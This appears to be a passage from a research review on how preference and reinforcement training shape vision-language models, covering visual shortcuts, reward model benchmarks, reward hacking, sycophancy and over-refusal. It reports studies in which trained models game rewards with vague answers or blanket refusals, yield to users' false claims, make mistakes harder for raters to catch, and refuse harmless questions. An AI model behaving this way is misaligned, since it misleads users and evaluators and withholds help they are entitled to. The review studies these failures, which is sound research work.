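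The base model solved 17.5 percent of the problems. Training with diagrams added 23.8 points, training without images added 13.7, and training with grey rectangles added 12.5. The model could therefore make more than half of the improvement without seeing a diagram during this training. In a 7B model, grey rectangles gave 78 percent of the full gain. For the 3B models, the proportion was about the same on problems where the base model had already given a readable answer, so they had not simply learned the answer format.

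These gains are still useful. When Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams from the test, all the trained versions did little better than the base model, so the training improved how they used information from diagrams, perhaps through better calculation. It did much less for their ability to find things in a picture. Training with real diagrams raised the 3B model's score by less than 2 points on a task that asked for the coordinates of a named point.

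In longer runs, the model got worse at finding named points. After 400 steps with real diagrams and a trainable image encoder, its score on this task had fallen from 45.5 to about 41 percent, while its score on geometry problems had risen from 17.5 to about 44 percent. The 7B model did not show this pattern in its shorter run, where training with diagrams raised its score on the named-point task by 3.5 points.

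Two other projects found similar effects. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) masked every image in a training set of physics problems, and reinforcement learning still raised accuracy on tests with the images intact. They attribute this to cues in the remaining text and recurring patterns in the problems. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) tested a model trained with DAPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, on the mathematics benchmark MathVista. The model scored 61.9 percent with the original images and 65.4 percent with blank ones.

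Larger and more recent models also use text better than images. Xiang and colleagues wrote each physics problem in four versions, moving information step by step from the text into the picture. GPT-5.4 solved 67.4 percent of the text versions and 53.0 percent of the image-only versions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74.0 to 46.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 71.0 to 66.5 percent. High-school students scored 54 percent on the text versions and 56 percent on the image-only versions. The models' largest average drop came when numbers and labels moved into the diagram. These models went through many kinds of training, so the results do not show that preference training caused the gap.

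### When a video model stops using the order of events

Most of these experiments measure the model after training, but Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, followed a shortcut as it formed. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO-style reinforcement learning on questions about videos, and regularly tested it on 640 other five-choice questions about the order of events. The model answered each question once with the intact video and once with the frames shuffled. An unchanged answer suggests that the model did not use the order of the frames.

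To control the shortcut, Xu subtracted a penalty of strength λ from the reward whenever a correct answer stayed the same after shuffling. The rewards for answers in the required format are as follows.

| Answer to the intact video | Answer after shuffling | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | The same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

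Without a penalty, the share of unchanged answers stayed at 75 to 78 percent until about step 16, then rose to 91 percent within roughly a dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. With λ at 1, the share rose to about 89 percent and then fell to 67, so the shortcut formed and then partly reversed. With λ at 2, the share fell earlier and settled at around 48 percent, with larger swings.

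The timing of the penalty also mattered. Xu took saved copies of the unpenalized model from different points in training and continued each for 50 steps with λ at 1. Starting before the rise brought the share of unchanged answers down to 60 percent. Starting during the rise left it at 74 to 78 percent, and starting afterwards left it at 78 to 88 percent.

The title overstates what changed, because three quarters of the answers already did not depend on frame order before the rise. The test does not show that the model ignored the pictures, because the shuffled videos still contained every frame and the model may have answered from a single one.

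The penalty had a high price in accuracy. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| λ | Unchanged answers | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated the original accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflation. A less favourable explanation is also consistent with the rewards. Under either penalty, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct one that stays correct when the frames are shuffled, even if one frame contains the answer. The model may therefore have learned to give wrong answers to some questions it could have answered correctly. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of correct answers that depended on frame order rose by 13 points, while overall accuracy fell by 27 points.

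The study uses one model and one kind of penalty, and only the run without a penalty was repeated. Its evidence that shortcuts can form suddenly and that early correction works better is stronger than its evidence for any particular value of λ.

### Questions that cannot be answered blind

Ye and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the questions. They drew labelled points on a grid and asked, for example, for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point. In one picture this point is at (−1, −1), and in an otherwise identical one it is at (6, −1). The question is the same, so a model that ignores the picture cannot get both right. The questions must also be neither too easy nor too hard, or GRPO cannot learn from them.

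Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model on 2,880 such questions, with 8 or 12 points in each picture, and tested it on pictures with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5 percent to 74.0 percent after 30 steps and to 87.5 percent after 100. At step 30, versions trained on grey rectangles instead of the pictures had gained almost nothing, unlike versions trained that way on the geometry problems. When they added a caption containing the answer to each training picture, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, even though the pictures were still there.

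The skill carried over to coordinate tasks created independently of the training questions, but those tasks also use points on a grid. A program can move a point and calculate the new answer exactly. Photographs of damaged motorcycles would need edits like those of Deng and colleagues, who discarded some edits because the editing model had changed the wrong thing or failed to make the change.

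## Whether learned rewards stay reliable during training

A reward model that scores answers by their wording alone is unreliable from the start. Even a model that scores ordinary answers well can become unreliable later, because training changes the answers it has to score.

Suppose one in 1,000 answers from the reference model invents a number plate that is unreadable in the photograph, and the reward model wrongly scores these answers 1 point above all others. About 0.2 percent of random pairs contain one such answer and one ordinary one, so the reward model could still put 99.8 percent of test pairs in the right order. But under the ideal RLHF policy at β = 0.1, the extra point makes these answers about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, and invented number plates rise from 0.1 to 96 percent of all answers.

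Milder forms of search do less damage. If developers leave the policy unchanged and pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers, a method called best-of-N selection, the chosen answer includes an invented plate only 1.6 percent of the time.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term "proxy gap" for the difference between what developers want and what the reward measures. They suggest that some gap is unavoidable because a reward compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Their argument applies to both checkable and learned rewards. It is a hypothesis, but it explains why strong optimization can expose reward errors that ordinary tests miss.

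### How researchers test reward models

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers chosen to be difficult. The researchers had four small vision-language models judge a large pool of existing pairs and kept the 3,785 that all four got wrong. Human checks reduced these to 932 pairs about general requests and hallucination. Another 318 pairs test reasoning, using labels that GPT-4o drafted and people verified.

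GPT-4o got 65.8 percent of the 1,250 pairs right. Qwen2-VL-7B got 28.3 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, partly because it was one of the four models used to find the pairs. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random instead, Gemini models scored above 95 percent. A score on this benchmark therefore shows how well a judge handles hard cases, but is a poor guide to how often it errs on ordinary ones.

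Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, collected 5,211 pairs of answers covering general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For knowledge and mathematics, they paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so that style would reveal little about which was right. Experts, who were paid $250 an hour, then checked the reasoning and rejected about 40 percent of these pairs because the correct result came from faulty steps.

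A model can more easily pass some of the other categories for the wrong reason. In the social bias questions, the right answer is always that the picture doesn't show the trait in question, such as whether a person is rich. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that two reward models trained by the same recipe scored 99.8 and 18.7 percent on this category. Their scores depended on answer length, and one model favored longer answers while the other favored shorter ones.

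### The best scores so far

When Multimodal RewardBench came out in February 2025, the best models scored 72 percent. In April 2026, *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported 79.3 percent for its own reward model and 75.3 percent for GPT-5.2. *MSRL* reported 91.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. On VL-RewardBench, *DT2IT-MRM* reported 83.5 percent, the highest score in its comparison, and 70.2 percent for GPT-5.2.

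Some of the published scores look doubtful. BaseReward, the closest rival on VL-RewardBench, has a reported overall score of 82.2 percent, but its scores on the three categories imply about 86. Zhang and colleagues found that the developers of another model, R1-Reward, had always put the right answer first in the test. When Zhang and colleagues retested the model, it scored 50.8 percent, about the same as guessing.

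A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 of the human-ranked pairs from *MM-RLHF*. It scored 94.7 percent on that project's own test of 170 pairs but, despite the human labels, only 51.2 percent on VL-RewardBench. The researchers think such models learn the style of the stronger systems that tend to write the winning answers.

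Reward benchmarks for video have similar weaknesses. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticizes two of them for using answers that average only 133 and 104 tokens, when current video models reason at length before answering. Answers in its own benchmark average 1,143 tokens. The benchmark also uses majority voting, because a judge that sees each pair only once may favour whichever answer comes first.

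### Whether a high score predicts better training

Li and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how useful a judge is. Six judges each picked the best of eight answers to academic questions about images. Judges with higher benchmark scores produced larger accuracy gains, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91 for the two models that wrote the answers. The best judge, GPT-4o, raised one model's accuracy from 35.7 to 52.5 percent.

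Six judges are a small sample, and the test questions came from MMMU-Pro, which had also supplied some of the benchmark's questions. A judge that can solve such questions itself will do well on both the test and the benchmark. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, which covered captions as well as questions, a reward model's benchmark score did not predict how much it improved selection. On a set of hard questions in the same project, where the most common answer was often wrong, a 2B reward model chose better answers than an 8B one that scored higher on VL-RewardBench. A judge with no reward training did about as well as either.

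Zhang and colleagues compared using three reward models to pick the best of four answers with using them to build preference pairs for DPO training. The gains below are for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, in points on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a test of general answer quality.

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Gain from selection | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8% | 66.6% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
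| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5% | 79.3% | 12.0 | 5.9 |

The reward model with the best benchmark scores also gave the best training results. But Skywork-VL Reward, which beat IXC-2.5-Reward on both benchmarks and in selection, did worse in DPO on this test and two others. A high benchmark score is a reason to try a reward model, but it does not guarantee better training. Even the DPO experiment puts limited optimization pressure on the reward, because the set of pairs is fixed.

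### A controlled test of reward hacking

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, let policies produce new answers. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly on questions about images, where the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. After supervised training, they trained the models with GRPO on 649 questions, with eight answers to each, and then tested them on 320 questions.

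The researchers compared three rewards. The simplest, called outcome-only, uses both the structure of the output and the question's risk label, although they describe it as scoring only structure. A program looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and gives the following points.

| Question | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 0.5 |

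If a policy assigns probability *p* to a question being risky, its expected reward is 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) for refusing and the negative of that for answering. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above one third. In the training set, 36 percent of the questions were risky, so a policy that could not distinguish risky questions from the rest would do best to refuse everything.

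The reward also favours empty answers. Any answer to a harmless question earns 1.5 points, right or wrong, plus 0.1 if it is longer than five words and minus 0.01 per word. A vague reply of six words therefore earns 1.54 points, while a careful description of 100 words earns 0.6.

The answer-aware reward adds as many as 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. The points are proportional to the square root of the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, so a response with a quarter of those words gets 1.5 of these points. The evidence-aware reward also gives points for mentioning things on a list of what the image shows, and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

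### Measuring failures that the reward encouraged

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged each response using the image, the question, the risk label and a reference answer. It labelled a response as hacking if, for example, the response was an unnecessary refusal or a generic reply. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses with this label. The judge also gave a score from 0 to 10 to responses from before and after reinforcement learning, and these scores show what share got worse.

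A further measure, the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR), counts only responses whose reward rose:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{after}}) > r(y_{\text{before}})\big)$$

Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 responses as hacking, and the reward rose for 50 of the 100, including 25 of the labeled ones. The NRFR is then 25 out of 50, or 50 percent. This is above the 40 percent rate across all responses, so the reward rose disproportionately on responses labeled as hacking.

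Yao and colleagues found this pattern with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, at 2B and 32B. They conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures. The NRFR alone is not enough to show this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response to the same question was already bad. The share of responses that got worse is more direct evidence.

### What changed with scale and with better rewards

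Hacking became rarer as the models grew, and it was always rarest with the answer-aware reward.

| Model | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The 18.3 percent hacking rate understates the harm done by the outcome-only reward. The judge rated 54.9 percent of the 32B model's responses worse than before reinforcement learning, so at least 36.6 percent were worse without counting as hacking. The points for short, vague replies may explain many of these, although a response counts as worse even if its score fell only slightly.

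With the answer-aware reward, the 32B model's average score rose by 0.22 points out of 10, but 26.4 percent of its responses still got worse.

Adding ambiguous questions to training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6 to 48.1 percent with the outcome-only reward. This reward gives more points for refusing an ambiguous question than for answering it, whatever the image shows. But the rate also rose from 25.5 to 30.6 percent with the answer-aware reward, which favours answering, so the points for refusals cannot fully explain the increase.

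A separate experiment gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for similar refusals, and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, the hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent, depending on model size. With RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others, it was 67 to 68 percent. With DAPO, it was 67.2 percent in the 2B model and 45.5 percent in the 8B model. The reward is unrealistic, but the experiment shows that the algorithm affects how fully a policy exploits a bad reward.

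### Charts and visual evidence

Yao and colleagues also trained the 2B model on questions about charts, rewarding only the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. This failure was milder than the one on the safety questions, since accuracy did improve slightly, but the reward alone would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

The results on visual evidence are mixed. On the safety questions, the evidence-aware reward caused more hacking than the answer-aware one at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. The program checks only for words, so a response can earn reward by naming objects without using them to answer the question. On the chart questions, a model judged whether the image supported the response, and adding its judgement lowered hacking from 10.0 to 8.5 percent.

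The researchers conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. This is plausible, but they changed the task along with the check. The same model also judged both the evidence during training and the final results, so the policy may have learned to satisfy that model. A fair test would use both checks on the same questions and a different model to judge the final results.

People might have disagreed with that final judge's labels, which limits the whole study. The reference answers also came from a Qwen model, and the researchers tested no other model family. Above all, they wrote the rewards as rules instead of learning them from people's preferences.

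### Rewards learned from people

In LLaVA-RLHF, the policy at first raised its reward by writing longer answers that were no more accurate. Learning the reward from human preferences did not prevent this reward hacking. Reward hacking also occurred in image generation with PickScore, another reward learned from human preferences.

Sun and colleagues did not measure how often LLaVA-RLHF exploited its reward model, so we cannot tell from the two projects whether policies exploit learned rewards more often than written rules. The shortcuts differed, since the reward model trained on human preferences favoured long answers, while the outcome-only reward favoured short answers and refusals.

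In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) used a program to score the answers it could check, for about three quarters of the 21,192 training questions, and a learned reward model to score the rest. The accuracy reward rose during training while answers became shorter, which often made them less correct.

Their remedy penalizes a wrong answer if it is shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. If the correct answers have 40 and 60 tokens, a wrong answer of 25 tokens loses points for being 15 tokens too short, up to a fixed maximum. Sun and colleagues had to penalize most long answers instead. A length correction therefore works only if developers have already seen whether the policy's answers are getting shorter or longer.

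### Fresh labels and several reward models

Collecting new comparisons during training is the most direct defence, because a policy that exploits an error in the reward model also makes that error easier to find. In the number-plate example, only 0.2 percent of the original pairs compared an answer containing an invented plate with an ordinary answer. Once 96 percent of answers contain an invented plate, about 8 percent of new pairs make that comparison. A rater who compared 300 new pairs would see about 25 such pairs, and the reward model could learn from those labels.

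*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives some support for this with generated pictures. An image model generated 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether they matched. A randomly chosen picture passed 76.5 percent of the time. Choosing pictures with a reward model trained on the detector's verdicts about the image model's own pictures raised the pass rate by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for reward models trained on planted errors. The 5.4-point gain is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 10.3 points. The same detector supplied the training labels and scored the results, and the image model was not trained on the reward.

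Fresh labels also cost money, so Sun and colleagues gave captions to their reward model instead. Fresh labels correct only the errors that the labeller notices. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in a way that leaves both missing the same errors.

Another option is to score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score. If only one model overrates answers that invent number plates, the others' lower scores remove the advantage, but all the models may make the same mistake. Yao and colleagues cite a study of image generation by Hong and colleagues (2026) in which combining rewards only partly solved the problem. Using the lowest score also penalizes good answers that a single reward model underrates.

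### Penalties for drift and better checks

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 in the number-plate example would strengthen the KL penalty and keep invented plates to about 0.3 percent of answers instead of 96 percent. But it would hold back a rare and excellent answer just as much, because the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move. Yao and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 throughout, and the policies still learned to exploit the rewards. They did not try other strengths on the safety questions, so their results do not show how much a stronger penalty would have helped.

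Better checks reduce the error itself. The largest improvement in the safety experiments came from comparing responses with a reference answer, even though the program only matched words. This method needs a reference for every question, which is difficult to provide when many different answers would be good.

How developers combine the checks also matters. In the evidence-aware reward, points for naming visible objects can partly make up for a poor answer. A stricter design makes the visual check a gate that a response must pass, not a source of extra points. For visual evidence, Yao and colleagues recommend either a model judge or a gate like the one in a method called PEARL, but they did not test a gate. If keyword matching is the only check available, they advise leaving visual evidence out of the reward.

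They also recommend monitoring the NRFR during training. This requires a judge stronger than the reward, but the judge only has to score a sample of the answers, so the check can be more careful than would be practical at every step. In the outcome-only run with the 2B model, the reward rose steadily while the judge's scores fell, and this check would have shown the problem well before training ended.

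## Whether pleasing a rater makes a more honest and useful partner

A reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly and still train a poor assistant, because the answer a rater prefers may not be the one that helps the user. Raters may prefer a short description because it contains no mistakes, even though it omits most of what the user needed. They may also prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user because it sounds supportive, or a refusal because it looks safe.

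### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose the insurance assessor's photograph shows ten objects. A short description mentions four of them, or 40 percent, and makes no errors. A longer one mentions eight, or 80 percent, but adds a helmet that isn't there, so one in nine of the objects it lists is false. A rater who has to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations must pick the short one. An assessor compiling an inventory would probably prefer the longer one and cross out the helmet.

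Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, combine the two measures in a caption score. If *H* is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image and *C* is coverage, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{caption score} = \frac{2(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}$$

The short description scores 57 percent and the longer one 84 percent.

Long and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination by making a model say less. In detailed descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made an average of 41.6 separate factual claims before this training, 31.7 after training with GRPO, and 24.3 after training with DAPO. Its caption score on AMBER fell from 76.5 percent to 69.9 percent with GRPO and 61.1 percent with DAPO. The image-contrast method mDPO also lowered both Bunny-3B's hallucinations and its coverage.

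Long and colleagues give two reasons. Most datasets list only some of the objects in a picture, so a true statement about an unlisted object receives no reward. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so one invented object can make all the accurate statements around it less likely. The model can most easily avoid the penalty by making fewer claims. Rewarding each whole answer for its caption score increased coverage, but it also raised the share of false objects to 17 percent.

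### Scoring each part of an answer

Their method, SCAPO, scores each part of a description separately. For this, the researchers had a Qwen model mark 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 photographs. For each kind of object, people checked 30 random photographs, and the researchers revised the model's instructions until a fresh sample contained no errors.

During training, a program splits each description into subsentences (roughly clauses) and looks up the objects they mention. If the photograph shows a parked motorcycle with a helmet on the handlebar, the rewards could be as follows.

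| Subsentence | What the program finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A red motorcycle is parked by the road, | A real object, mentioned for the first time | 1 |
| a man is sitting on it, | An absent object | −1 |
| a helmet hangs from the handlebar, | A real object, mentioned for the first time | 1 |
| and the mood is peaceful. | No listed object | −0.1 |

A subsentence that only repeats real objects gets a reward of 0. Each reward is used as the advantage for the tokens in that subsentence, so the penalty for the invented man does not apply to the words about the helmet. The small penalty in the last row discourages vague filler.

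| Object labels used in the test | Absent objects, before | After | Coverage, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9% | 4.8% | 64.0% | 73.2% |
| COCO | 15.1% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 73.7% |
| The researchers' own | 11.8% | 9.4% | 50.5% | 69.6% |

Almost all of the improvement on AMBER is in coverage. The model mentioned more objects at nearly the same error rate, so it also mentioned slightly more false ones. For every 100 objects in the AMBER images, these rates imply 64 true and 3.3 false mentions before training, and 73 true and 3.7 false mentions afterwards. This is a good trade for an assessor who checks the list against the photograph, but less so for one who copies it into her report. On MMHal-Bench, the number of answers with a hallucination fell from 38 to 32 out of 96. The method also helped the newer Qwen3-VL, though less, raising its AMBER caption score from 76.0 to 78.8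 percent.

SCAPO rewards a model only for naming objects, which limits what the model can learn from it. "The number plate is unreadable" would lose 0.1 points unless number plates are among the 160 kinds of object. The published procedure also has no step for negation, so "there is no man on it" would apparently count as mentioning an absent man and lose a full point. The method corrects the tendency to say less, but it could discourage the warnings and corrections the assessor needs.

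### How comparisons reward agreement

In text models, researchers have often traced sycophancy to human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, which found that whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people would prefer it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose the assessor writes that the motorcycle was moving, although it is plainly parked. If raters choose an answer that agrees with her over one that corrects her 55 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives agreement a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. For the ideal RLHF policy, the odds of agreeing become

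$$\frac{P^*(\text{agree})}{P^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}]}$$

where "correct" stands for correcting the user. If every agreeing answer has the same 0.2-point advantage, the last factor at β = 0.1 is *e*², or about 7.4. A model that agreed with her in 20 percent of its answers before training would then do so in 65 percent. A model that had agreed in only 1 percent would reach 7 percent. Training therefore does most harm when the model was already wavering, which is likely when it can't make out the picture.

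A majority of raters favouring agreement does not always cause this. If they prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose the correction 95 percent of the time in the tenth, the average reward is higher for correction. Raters may also prefer agreement because they share the user's mistake, without meaning to flatter anyone.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions in which the user suggested something false. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. The experiment used only text, and the researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers.

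### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open text models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows the models' sycophancy before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
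|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0% | 60.5 → 63.8% | 50.9 → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8% | 79.6 → 81.8% | 84.8 → 92.0% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2% | 83.9 → 87.9% | 74.5 → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had already made all three models much more likely to flatter users and agree with their opinions, though less likely to abandon correct answers.

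This is strong evidence that sycophancy can arise without preference training, but weaker evidence against the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. All three developers trained directly on preference pairs, so their training did not involve searching for answers that a learned reward overrates. Some scores were also so high before the preference stage that they had little room to rise.

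OLMo 3's scores rose on all three tests, which fits with *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which found that the model became more sycophantic during DPO. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase, while six methods that contrast chosen with rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as the original DPO. The model apparently learned from a difference between the systems that wrote the two sets of answers, even though the chosen answers did not look especially sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, so developers may not be able to fix such data by deleting the worst pairs.

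### When the user contradicts the picture

A wrong hint can change what a model reports about an image. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models gave a wrong answer after the user suggested that a picture showed two players.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five recent models on clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs used to test for stereotypes. They kept only the questions a model had answered correctly without pressure. They had the user assert a wrong answer in five ways, such as a bare statement, a claim of authority or an appeal to what other people think. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer.

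| Model | Bare statement with the question | Average of five kinds of pressure | Average when the pressure came after its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53% | 37% | 11% |

A bare statement generally worked better than a show of confidence or authority. Perhaps the models treated a bare statement as information about the problem and one with "I'm certain" as an opinion.

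The highest rates came from yes-or-no questions about pathology images. When the user objected after Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered, the model abandoned its reasoning in 96 percent of these cases. But it had answered only 94 of the 150 pathology questions correctly. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest with even odds, about 56 of those 94 correct answers were guesses. Abandoning a guess when someone objects is reasonable. Presenting a guess as a finding is worse, but this test doesn't measure that.

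Weak image evidence seems to make models easier to sway. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions with an image and with a written description that contained the answer. A user's opinion changed GPT-4o's answer in 12.4 percent of cases with images and 7.5 percent with text. When the researchers reduced the images to a sixteenth of their resolution, the rate for the open model InternVL2-8B rose from 19.5 to 22.2 percent. These rates include changes from wrong answers to correct ones, and reading a stated answer is easier than finding it in a picture.

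Moral judgements about images can shift in the same way. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, 2026) reports average sycophancy rates of 33.5 to 42.9 percent for open models and 7.3 to 16.4 percent for proprietary ones when a user disagreed without offering new evidence. Like the other image tests described here, this one compares finished models and does not isolate the effect of preference training.

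### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Anyone who knows the right answer can easily spot sycophancy, but raters often don't know it. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF on text tasks could make wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model makes crude and subtle mistakes equally often, and raters catch 80 percent of the crude ones but only 20 percent of the subtle ones. If an uncaught mistake scores 1 point and a caught one scores 0, a subtle mistake averages 0.8 points and a crude one 0.2. Training then removes the crude mistakes first, and raters approve a growing share of the mistakes that remain.

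A direct multimodal counterpart would compare how often people approve a model's wrong answers about images before and after RLHF. Two of the studies with images address part of this question. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine open models blank images. In 28 percent of cases, the model's internal state indicated that the image was missing, but the model still made up an answer. About 80 percent of these answers gave the reader no sign that the image was blank. The newer Qwen3-VL models almost never did this.

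Islam and colleagues' experiment suggests that written reasoning would not help the reader much either. When a model changed its answer to agree with a user, its reasoning nearly always changed too, so the assessor would receive an argument for her own mistake. When the researchers put back the correct reasoning that three of the models had produced without pressure, 79 percent of the sycophantic answers to mathematical questions became right again, but only 31 percent of those to pathology questions did. Neither study shows that preference training caused the problem.

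### Refusing harmless requests

Raters who judge safety may reasonably prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The difficulty is keeping the model from learning to refuse harmless questions too. SPA-VL, a set of preference pairs from 2024, covers safety in questions about images. A single reward model trained on such pairs combines safety and helpfulness in one score, so developers cannot adjust the balance afterwards.

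Safe RLHF-V separates the two. One model learns to score helpfulness, *r*, and another learns to score harm, *c*. Training then maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit *d*:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(I,x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(I,x,y)] \le d$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is to reward each answer with *r* − λ*c*. The weight λ rises while average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below.

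Suppose a user sends a photograph of a motorcycle lock and asks how to break it. Instructions score 2 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, while a refusal scores −1 and 0. Refusing has the higher total score if λ, the weight on harm, is above 0.75. Now suppose the assessor sends a photograph of a crash with blood on the road and asks where the rider fell. A proper answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harm, so refusing has the higher total only if λ is above 6. Any weight between 0.75 and 6 correctly favours refusing the first request and answering the second.

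This works only if the harm model interprets the picture correctly. If it gives the assessor's answer a harm score of 4 because the picture shows blood, she is refused whenever the person asking about the lock is. The mix of training questions also matters, because a set full of dangerous requests raises λ, and the higher weight then applies to everyone's questions.

A fall in harmful answers therefore does not by itself show that safety training worked, because a model that refused everything would produce none. The test also needs to count how many harmless questions that look dangerous the model refuses. Yao and colleagues' automated safety reward, for example, often favoured refusal.

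### Training a model to stand its ground

Defenders of preference training can reply that all these faults come from particular labels and instructions. If raters reward agreement, the remedy is to reward disagreement when the user is wrong. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* by using DPO to train LLaVA-1.5 to prefer answers that kept to the facts when a user proposed something false. Sycophancy fell from 94.6 to about 5 percent, so preference training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

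But the share of valid corrections that the model accepted fell from 98.6 to about 2 percent, even though the training objective gave equal weight to accepting them. The original model's high rate didn't show good judgment, since it accepted almost anything. After training, the model almost always kept its first answer, whatever the user said.

Pi and colleagues found the same trade-off with supervised training. They then trained Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the image and consider whether the user's remark was misleading or helpful before answering. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming the user is right in half of all disputes.

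| Training | Gives up a right answer | Accepts a valid correction | Right after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 34.4% | 61% |
| Resist misleading users | 0.6% | 6.2% | 53% |
| Describe, reflect, answer | 3.5% | 28.9% | 63% |

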